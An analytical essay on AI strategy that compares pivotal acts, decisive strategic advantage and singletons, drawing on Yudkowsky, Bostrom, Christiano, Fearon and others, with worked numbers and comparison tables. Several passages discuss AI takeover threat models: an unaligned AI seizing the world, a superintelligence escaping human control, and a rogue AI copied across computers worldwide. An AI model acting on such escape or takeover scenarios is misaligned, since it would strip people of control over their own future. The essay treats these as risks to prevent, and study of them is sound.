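Arbital treats the search for a pivotal act as the central question about limited AI. Most of the potential pivotal acts it lists are jobs for a task-directed AGI, such as uploading people or preventing hostile superintelligences. But the list also includes making the smartest people far more intelligent, which wouldn't require an AGI, at least in principle. Dewey's four strategies of 2015 likewise included international coordination.

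So the definition doesn't require an AI. The belief that a pivotal act needs one comes from an argument that Yudkowsky sketched in his discussion with Ngo and developed in *AGI Ruin* (2022). There he considers a "pivotal weak act", which would stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and which an AI too weak to be dangerous could do but people couldn't already do without it. He says that no such act exists, because if people can't do the job unaided, they need an AI that can do things they were nowhere near working out for themselves, and such an AI is no longer weak enough to be safe for that reason alone.

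He thinks people can't do the job now mostly for political reasons. Other actors, about as strong as the people who want to solve the problem, don't want them to solve it. His example was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety. He argued that an AI that posted well-argued messages about science on Twitter would not stop that laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

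He also thought that an agreement among the big companies to hold back would not be enough, because weaker actors would catch up. He estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

Political obstacles can disappear without any new technology. Suppose a town needs a flood wall, but its council has voted against building one every year for ten years. The votes show that the council is stubborn, but they don't show that the wall requires a superhuman engineer. If the council had a 5% chance of voting yes each year, there would still be about a 60% chance of ten refusals in a row. Similarly, governments' failure to end the danger by 2022 was only weak evidence that they never could.

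Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that holding back only delays the deadline unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely worldwide. He evidently didn't expect this, but the draft treaty aims at something similar by banning research as well as large training runs.

MIRI turned to governments in 2023 partly because such obstacles seemed to be weakening. It thought ChatGPT had shifted the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people treat as respectable, and called this "a glimmer of hope".

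There have been further signs of movement since then. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter from June, mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on the existential threat from AI, and that Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. By the autumn, MIRI had cited calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. It had also compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017.

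None of this amounts to a halt. Sanders told the forum that the Senate had had "no serious discussion about this existential threat". A company that wants the option to pause may never use it, and a government willing to discuss AI governance may still refuse to close its own laboratories. These events show that the political obstacles to a halt can weaken, but they give little idea of whether those obstacles will weaken enough to allow one.

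Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if read as a claim about time. On this reading, people could perhaps end the danger without AI, but not before somebody builds an AGI that kills everyone. That is a forecast about politics, however, and new events can change it, whereas his original argument was supposed to show that only AI could end the danger.

A commenter under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence alone would need no political ability, and an absolute ruler of the world would need no technical ability. Neither is plausible, so a realistic plan needs some of both, with more of one making up for less of the other.

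The trade-off leaves a gap in the argument against weak acts. If governments are very close to agreeing on a halt, they may need only a little help, which a fairly weak AI might provide. For example, Alder could use its current system to design better ways of monitoring chips. The AI would then contribute to the pivotal act, but governments would carry it out. The size of the gap depends on how close governments are to agreeing. Another commenter thought most advocates of pivotal acts would happily leave the job to the United Nations if they saw any way to make it care, and summed up their frustration as "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan".

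### Burning the GPUs

Yudkowsky does not recommend burning all GPUs. In *AGI Ruin* he calls it "a mild overestimate" of the power that a pivotal act requires. He thinks an easier act would work, because the tiny machines would have to find GPUs all over the Earth, and an AI that could manage this would be needlessly difficult to align. He chose an overestimate deliberately. He expects every real pivotal act to lie outside the Overton window, and when people are outraged by this one, he can reassure them that nobody should actually do it. If burning all GPUs were the easiest act that would work, it would be the right thing to do, and he could not honestly deny favoring it.

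The example is useful for testing alignment proposals. Yudkowsky asks how someone who claims to have a way of making AI safe would use it to align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. Often a system built this way couldn't do anything so powerful, or if it could, the method would no longer make it easy to align. The AI also couldn't learn the task by trial and error, because people would notice the first failed attempt.

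This test concerns how much an AI can do, whether or not it uses violence. Uploading the fifty researchers also takes a very capable AI, but it damages nobody's property. People who object to "burn all GPUs" because it is violent are therefore objecting to something Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on.

Readers of Mayer's post pointed out that burning the GPUs once wouldn't be pivotal if the machines then switched themselves off, and neither would destroying the chip factories. The machines would have to keep working until something better was ready. Their makers would also have to win over the world's governments or build machines that governments couldn't stop, while keeping their own way to shut them down once people knew how to build aligned AI. Yudkowsky has said the act would count if the machines also prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU.

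### How much force?

Critch uses "forcibly" broadly. It covers hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware without hurting anyone, and threatening to do such things. Critch also includes using an AI to generate media campaigns that get a competitor closed down by legal means, because such campaigns would violate the norms of public communication even though they would cause no physical damage.

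Most people would use the word "force" more narrowly, but would still say that governments use force when they close a company that refuses to obey the law. The treaty relies on force in that sense. Governments would join it voluntarily, but nobody would ask for Birch's consent.

Mayer imagines an article that keeps its readers from building a misaligned AGI by accident. It is the clearest case of a pivotal act without force, and whoever writes it needs only an internet connection. Mayer uses it to show that the control needed to prevent misaligned AGI need not belong to any one person or institution. In this example, the control is spread across the minds of everyone who might otherwise have made the mistake.

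Mayer told a reader that the article would be pivotal if everyone who might ever build an AGI, including people not yet born, understood it and meant well. Mayer added that if someone did want to build a misaligned AGI, that many well-informed people might be able to get effective regulation passed. But regulation has to restrain people who won't cooperate, so force would again be needed as soon as one of the readers was malicious.

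Kosoy prefers to speak of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI rather than a "pivotal act". She finds that "pivotal act" carries too many assumptions and tends to derail discussions into unproductive political arguments. Her term leaves open who runs the defense and what form it takes, which she thinks is appropriate because nobody knows what is realistic. It does specify that the defense uses AI, because she wants to emphasize that solving alignment means designing an aligned AI capable enough to be useful for such a defense.

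Kosoy and MIRI therefore each drop a different part of the popular picture. Kosoy still relies on an aligned AI but leaves open whether it uses force, while MIRI no longer relies on an aligned AI but does rely on governments to enforce a ban. Kosoy's term is less likely to start an argument, but it postpones the questions Yudkowsky asked Critch. A defense that waits for Birch's AI to attack may come too late, but acting earlier means interfering with Birch before it has done any visible harm.

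How much force a pivotal act needs depends on how it ends the acute risk period. If alignment becomes easy, nobody has to force Cedar to do anything, though someone might still have to stop a malicious developer. Keeping AGI out of reach usually requires someone to keep the chips or the knowledge away from people who want them. The definition of a pivotal act doesn't require force, but most plans that leave no one able to build an unsafe AGI will need some power to stop the unwilling, and less of it if most developers agree to stop.

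The table compares the main cases. Only burning the GPUs clearly has all three features.

| Case | Does it need a single actor? | Does it need an AI? | Does it need force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning all GPUs | Yes, as people usually tell it | Yes | Yes, against property everywhere |
| Uploading fifty researchers | No, though one developer could do it | Yes, in Arbital's example | Not for the uploading, but perhaps to stop rivals afterwards |
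| Making people far more intelligent | No | No | No, but perhaps to stop rivals afterwards |
| AI immune system | No, many states and companies could build it | Probably, to detect rogue AIs | Yes, against rogue AIs and probably unwilling countries |
| Treaty to halt AI | No, but it needs both the United States and China | No | Yes, against those who break the ban |
| Article that teaches everyone alignment | No, though one author could write it | No | No, if nobody wants to build a misaligned AGI |
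| AI defense system | Left open | Yes | Left open |

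## Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

People often confuse a pivotal act with a world takeover, and two of Bostrom's terms help to distinguish them. A decisive strategic advantage is a position of power, and a singleton is a world order. A pivotal act is an event, and it need not start from a decisive strategic advantage or end in a singleton.

Suppose a country fears a poison-gas factory on a neighboring island. The country might have an army that could conquer the island, it might send a few boats one night to blow up the factory, and it might also govern the island. Any of these can be true without the others, since the army may never sail, the raid takes only a few boats, and the islanders may have voted to join the country.

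### Enough power to take over the world

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The size of the lead required depends on everyone else's capabilities. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. A country with a thousand nuclear missiles could wreck civilization, but it can't rule its rivals if they would destroy its cities in return.

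Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for an online reading group, summarizes Bostrom's argument that an AI project gains a decisive advantage if it gets far enough ahead of the others. In some of Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead, so whether such a lead is decisive depends largely on how much an AI can improve in that time. If going from human level to superintelligence takes ten years, a project six months behind the leader will have nearly finished when the leader does, but if it takes three months, that project won't have started yet.

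The gap in ability can also widen while the gap in time stays the same. Suppose Alder is one month ahead of Birch, and both companies' AIs double in capability every six months. Alder's AI is then always about 12% more capable than Birch's, which helps with sales but won't conquer anyone. Now suppose that AIs do more and more of the research, so that one doubling takes six months, the next takes three, the next takes six weeks, and so on. On this pattern, capability would become infinite after twelve months. If Alder is L months ahead and has s months to go, its AI is more capable than Birch's by a factor of

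1 + L/s.

With six months to go, a one-month lead makes Alder's AI 17% more capable than its rival's. With one day to go, the same lead makes it about 31 times as capable. No real process would continue to infinity, but this kind of growth is why Bostrom thought a project could start just behind the leader and still be hopelessly inferior when the leader reached superintelligence.

The gap also depends on whether ideas leak to rivals, whether a government seizes the leader's winnings, and how many people the project has to trust, which may be fewer if it can rely on obedient AIs. The leader might even be a small team, if most of the necessary insights are public and only the last pieces need putting together. But the people who build the AI may not end up controlling it, since a government that saw what was coming might take over the project.

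Whoever has a decisive strategic advantage could use it to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely to do this than a group of people, partly because people dislike large risks. A member of Grace's reading group imagined the United States facing a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction. American leaders would probably have refused, but an AI that wanted the resources of distant galaxies and followed no moral rules might accept.

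The group also discussed whether the United States had a decisive advantage when it was the only country with atomic bombs. One member thought it might have, if it had attacked Soviet cities and built more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would probably have driven it to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle this now, and American leaders could have settled it only by starting the war. The owner of a powerful AI might also be unable to find out whether its advantage is decisive without acting on it.

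### Why AI might not be enough

In a dissent he contributed to Grace's summary, Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners can earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. He also argued that a small group with a better technology will do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology makes up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. The estimate is less reassuring for larger projects, since one that spends $100 billion would only have to become 100 times more productive.

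A reader objected that the team wouldn't have to outproduce the world, because it could target the world's armies or steal assets. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought a government was more likely to confiscate a rich AI company's assets than the company was to steal everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. They disagreed mainly about how likely such a jump is.

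Grace added that AIs could do far more than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage. If Alder sells its AI to ten thousand customers, each copy may work for its buyer, in which case nobody controls them all.

People who expect a decisive advantage often compare it to the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report's claim that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Grace's readers had argued about the same example. A few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire of millions, and then another in Peru, but European diseases and large numbers of local rebels helped them. One reader replied that an AI would find human allies too, and that it might advise one side in a world war and somehow be in charge when the war ended.

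The Aztecs, however, had nothing like nuclear weapons. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that these weapons will keep protecting states from conquest even if a rival has AGI. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been basically helpless against a determined great power unless another great power defended it. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, although the United States has thousands more warheads.

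To undo this, an AI would have to let its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of those the rival launched. Suppose the rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and the AI gives the attacker a 95% chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is only 60%. To raise it to 99%, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of sinking each submarine. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that a single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one would probably make the attack pointless.

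Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate its chance of success. The defender can also use decoys to make the attack harder. Even perfect missile defense wouldn't stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a city. He thinks AGI is unlikely to overcome these obstacles unless it makes highly effective mind control possible.

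Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani broadly agree, but they worry that a country's weapons may be vulnerable for a while if AI improves faster than governments can adapt. An AI that got much better at finding missile launchers in existing satellite pictures would be especially dangerous because the other side might not notice, whereas everyone would see an ocean being filled with sensors and have time to respond. Bostrom's question about how fast an AI improves therefore matters here too. Winter-Levy also notes that the United States had unquestionable technological superiority over Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both, so superior technology doesn't guarantee political control.

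Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility of dominance more seriously. Scholars of international relations call the present system "anarchy" because no authority stands above states. Rendall and his co-authors think a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy. If the superintelligence escaped human control, it might become the "hierarch".

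Fearon asked how anyone could constructively define superintelligence, since by hypothesis nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

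This is a good reply, but it gives no reason to think there is a way to disarm a nuclear power. Fearon makes a strong case against sudden conquest by foreseeable means, but a weaker one against an AI that can find means people can't foresee. His case also concerns what states could do with AGI, and he says he has no considered view on AIs that threaten security on their own. A rogue AI with copies on computers all over the world has no capital city to threaten. Nuclear weapons could therefore keep Alder's government from dominating Birch's and still leave both governments helpless against Birch's AI.

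A false belief in a coming advantage could also start a war. Rendall and his co-authors give several reasons why governments might not attack a rival's AI program. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AIs rapidly improving themselves.

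### Does a pivotal act need a decisive advantage?

There is a simple argument that a pivotal act requires a decisive strategic advantage. A pivotal act has to stop every unsafe AI project, including those that powerful governments protect. Anyone who could make both the United States and China give up a technology they badly wanted could probably make them give up other things too. For example, an AI that could "burn all GPUs", finding and destroying every one despite the resistance of every army, would already be close to ruling the world.

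*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a plan of this kind, the "US National Project", in which the United States races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development everywhere. To succeed, the United States must stay ahead of other countries, keep its AI aligned, avoid a war, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent an authoritarian seizure of power at home. Barnett and Scher rate the plan's risks of war, of losing control of AI, and of locking in a bad future as high. They prefer an internationally agreed halt, for which they rate the first two risks as low and the third as medium.

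Their halt shows what is wrong with the simple argument. Governments that agree to stop don't need anyone to overpower them, and those that need some persuading may not need much. Suppose a government's rivals will stop their AGI projects only if it stops too. It will prefer to stop if

B < P + S,

where B is what it expects to gain by continuing, P is the punishment it expects for continuing, and S is what it gains if its rivals stop. To dominate the world, someone would need a P large enough to enforce any demand at all, including surrender. A halt needs only enough to enforce one demand, and S can do much of the work. If a government fears that its rivals' AI will kill everyone, S may be so large that it needs no threats.

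The value of S depends on whether everyone stops. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that if only the United States has superintelligence, China will expect near-total disempowerment, meaning the fall of the Communist Party or the loss of China's great-power status. If China's leaders believe this, an American demand that China alone stop offers them nothing in return and threatens everything they care about. They would probably resist it as fiercely as they would an invasion. But the same belief would make them more willing to accept a halt that also bound the United States.

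A demand about only one technology can still be very hard to enforce. American superiority has not stopped North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. Fearon explains such failures by saying that nuclear weapons turned conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches into auctions. The stronger side usually wins a wrestling match, but in the auction each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win. North Korea's leaders presumably care more about their own survival than anyone else cares about removing them. A country whose leaders thought their survival depended on AGI could probably hold out too.

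Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy paper by the research organization RAND that lists five great uncertainties about superintelligence. Two of them, listed as separate questions, are whether anyone can achieve a decisive strategic advantage and whether a government can suppress other people's AI programs. In a strategy that RAND calls "deterrence", the United States would halt its own most advanced AI work and use all its power to prevent foreign programs, destroying them if necessary. This would require a great deal of force, but the United States wouldn't need to have the best AI or be able to govern anyone else.

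A decisive advantage is therefore one way to carry out a pivotal act, but not the only one. Having the advantage also doesn't guarantee that the act happens. Alder might use its AI to get rich instead, or might fail to notice the one project that is about to kill everyone.

### A world with one decision-maker

Bostrom first used "singleton" in this sense in informal remarks that he published in 2002. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined it more carefully as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

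A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a human mind copied into a computer and improved until it could dominate the world. It doesn't need a leader. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count those cultures and their shared values together as an "agency".

A moral code could also become a singleton. Suppose the code tells its followers to treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people do so, everyone else has a selfish reason to join, as long as people can tell who is really following the code. If the code then spreads to everyone and is detailed enough to coordinate the behavior of the whole world, it is a singleton.

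People in a singleton might pursue all sorts of goals, as they do in a liberal democracy, and they might elect whoever makes the decisions. The only essential property all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each has a reason not to. The race between Birch and Cedar is such a problem, since Cedar's managers know the danger is real but don't want to come last.

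Bostrom gives several other examples of what a good singleton could prevent. It could stop arms races and keep rival groups from using up space's resources in a race to colonize it. It could also keep one group from seizing a decisive technological advantage and taking nearly everything for itself, or keep evolution from slowly turning people's descendants into something terrible.

The main danger is that a singleton might be bad. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. None of these remedies would work in a bad singleton. Surveillance and mind control might also make the singleton permanent. An attempt to create one by force could start a terrible war.

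The risk of relying on a single world government depends on what a bad government can do. Suppose there are ten independent states, each with a 10% chance of going badly wrong. There is a 65% chance that at least one does, but only one chance in ten billion that all ten do. If the danger is tyranny, a singleton with the same 10% risk is much worse, because with ten states people would almost certainly have somewhere to escape to. But if a single reckless state can kill everyone by building an unsafe AGI, the ten states have a 65% chance of disaster and the singleton has only 10%. This comparison assumes that a singleton is no more likely to go wrong than an ordinary state, which is doubtful, since it would have no rivals to restrain it.

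Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He saw the move from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations as a trend that might continue. He also thought a breakthrough in AI could give one agency a large enough lead to keep everyone else from catching up. The singleton would then result from a decisive strategic advantage, but the slow historical trend could produce one without it.

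### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives an argument that seems to make something close to a singleton necessary. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

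His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone strongly opposes.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
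3. People and governments have many different motives. Plenty of them mostly want money, status or power, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

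One of Bostrom's examples closely resembles the acute risk period. He imagines that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone, and that they needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler wouldn't stop for a 1% risk. A few powerful actors cause this problem, and Bostrom's remedy is global governance strong enough to make all of them wait.

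In another example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Agreements between governments wouldn't be enough, because even one person in a million willing to destroy a city would be too many. Bostrom thinks such a world might survive only if the police could watch nearly everyone. He imagines requiring people to wear a device with cameras and microphones around their necks, with AI monitoring the feeds for suspicious behavior. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

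AGI could become less like the atomic-bomb example and more like the glass-and-battery one. As long as training takes thousands of chips, governments mainly have to control large companies and one another. If better methods made training possible with a few chips, governments would have to watch individuals too. People who want to end the acute risk period without intrusive surveillance therefore have a good reason to act early.

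A world that completely left the semi-anarchic default condition would be close to a singleton, because it would need a reliable way to solve global coordination problems. But the acute risk period concerns only one black ball. Bostrom allows that targeted measures can protect against particular dangers, although he thinks they can't protect against every possible danger. He also says the global governance he has in mind need not be able to make states cooperate on many other issues. It could consist of strong international institutions, or of one superpower that can impose a solution on everyone in an emergency. That superpower would need something like a decisive advantage, but it could leave other countries alone the rest of the time.

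A singleton also wouldn't necessarily end the acute risk period, because coordination doesn't solve the alignment problem. Bostrom describes a kind of vulnerability in which the important decision-makers are perfectly coordinated but go ahead with a technology because they wrongly think it is worth the risk. For example, a world republic could vote fairly to build a superintelligence that most experts believed was aligned, and that superintelligence could kill everyone.

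### A singleton for one matter

Suppose an inspectorate could find and stop any unsafe AI project in the world but had no say over anything else. Countries would still set their own taxes, argue over borders and fight wars. Would this inspectorate be a small singleton?

An inspectorate that can't raise a tax or move a border seems to fall far short of the control that Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires, even if it controls AI completely. His examples of what a singleton controls are taxation and territory, so by "domain" he seems to mean the whole region in which the singleton is supreme.

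Whether the inspectorate is a singleton, though, depends on what it could do, not on what it chooses to do. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that hardly anyone notices in daily life because it only enforces a few background conditions such as security. It is still a singleton because nobody could defy it if it decided to do more. An AI powerful enough to defeat every army would likewise be a singleton even if it only watched for unsafe projects, but human inspectors with cameras and a register of chips would not be.

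Grace's reading group had come across the same difficulty. One reader suggested that a singleton could be a specialist that only prevented certain harmful kinds of evolution. Christiano wasn't sure what that would mean. Another reader imagined an AI that let human development continue as usual but blocked existential catastrophes. It could sabotage a dangerous project's hardware without attacking anybody, and it would limit how much power anyone else could acquire. That limit makes the AI a real singleton, because it prevents any threat to the AI's supremacy.

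The inspectorate's survival is a harder problem. If the United States and China can abolish it whenever they like, it isn't supreme, but the ban on unsafe AI lasts only as long as they want it to. Making the ban certain to last would require protecting the inspectorate against withdrawals, budget cuts, coups and wars that its members start over other issues. To prevent all of these by itself, the inspectorate would have to control armies and treasuries, which would make it a singleton even if its charter gave it only limited powers.

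But the ban doesn't have to be certain to last. If the inspectorate has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has an 82% chance of surviving for twenty years and a 37% chance of surviving for a hundred. Twenty years might be enough to solve alignment, and an ordinary institution could plausibly last that long. Treaties and nonproliferation efforts have helped limit nuclear weapons to nine states without a singleton. A similar limit might not be enough for AGI, because one careless state could cause a catastrophe.

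A rule can also last because people want to keep it. The moral code Bostrom describes lasts because each person does better by following it, and it becomes a singleton only if it is detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behavior. A code with a single rule against unsafe AI would leave nearly everything else undecided, so it would not be a singleton. The rule could still last without a higher authority if every government preferred to keep it as long as the others did, and each could check on the others. It could fail if a government stopped believing in the danger, or if someone managed to build an AGI in secret.

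The 2025 draft treaty is closer to this than to a singleton, because neither the United States nor China could rule the other and either could withdraw. The treaty would do much of what the imaginary inspectorate does as long as both countries stayed in and enforced it.

### Having some of the three without the rest

A decisive advantage, a pivotal act and a singleton can occur separately or together. In the table, "decisive advantage" means one that someone held before anything else in the case happened. Any singleton that can put down all threats has something like a decisive advantage over its own members once it exists.

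| Case | Decisive advantage | Pivotal act | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's AI could take over the world, but Alder only has it cure cancer | Yes | No | No |
| The United States and China lead a halt that holds until people have solved alignment | No | Yes | No |
| Countries gradually merge into a world republic that lets companies build any AI they like | No | No | Yes |
| Alder's AI stops every unsafe project for good, and Alder gives up the rest of its power | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
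| A dictator conquers the world with an AI and then builds a more powerful one without aligning it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Countries merge into a world republic that permanently prevents unsafe AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alder builds an aligned sovereign AI that takes charge of the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The dictator's singleton might not last long, because the new AI could be misaligned and replace it with a singleton of its own, which would be an existential catastrophe. An unaligned AI that seizes the world directly also has a decisive advantage and forms a singleton, but it does the opposite of a pivotal act. Using "pivotal act" to mean any takeover of the world obscures this distinction.

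The halt counts as a pivotal act only because it lasts until alignment is solved, and only if someone then makes sure every developer uses the solution.

The case in which Alder gives up its power is the least certain, because something has to keep stopping unsafe projects after Alder steps back. If Alder leaves that job to machines that nobody can resist or switch off, the machines may amount to a singleton that rarely acts. If it hands the job to an inspection agency that governments can overrule, there is no singleton, but those governments could later end the ban.

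Critch's worry about provoking rivals also applies here. Birch's government has no obvious way to check beforehand whether Alder will step back, so it might attack Alder's data centers to prevent a conquest Alder never planned.
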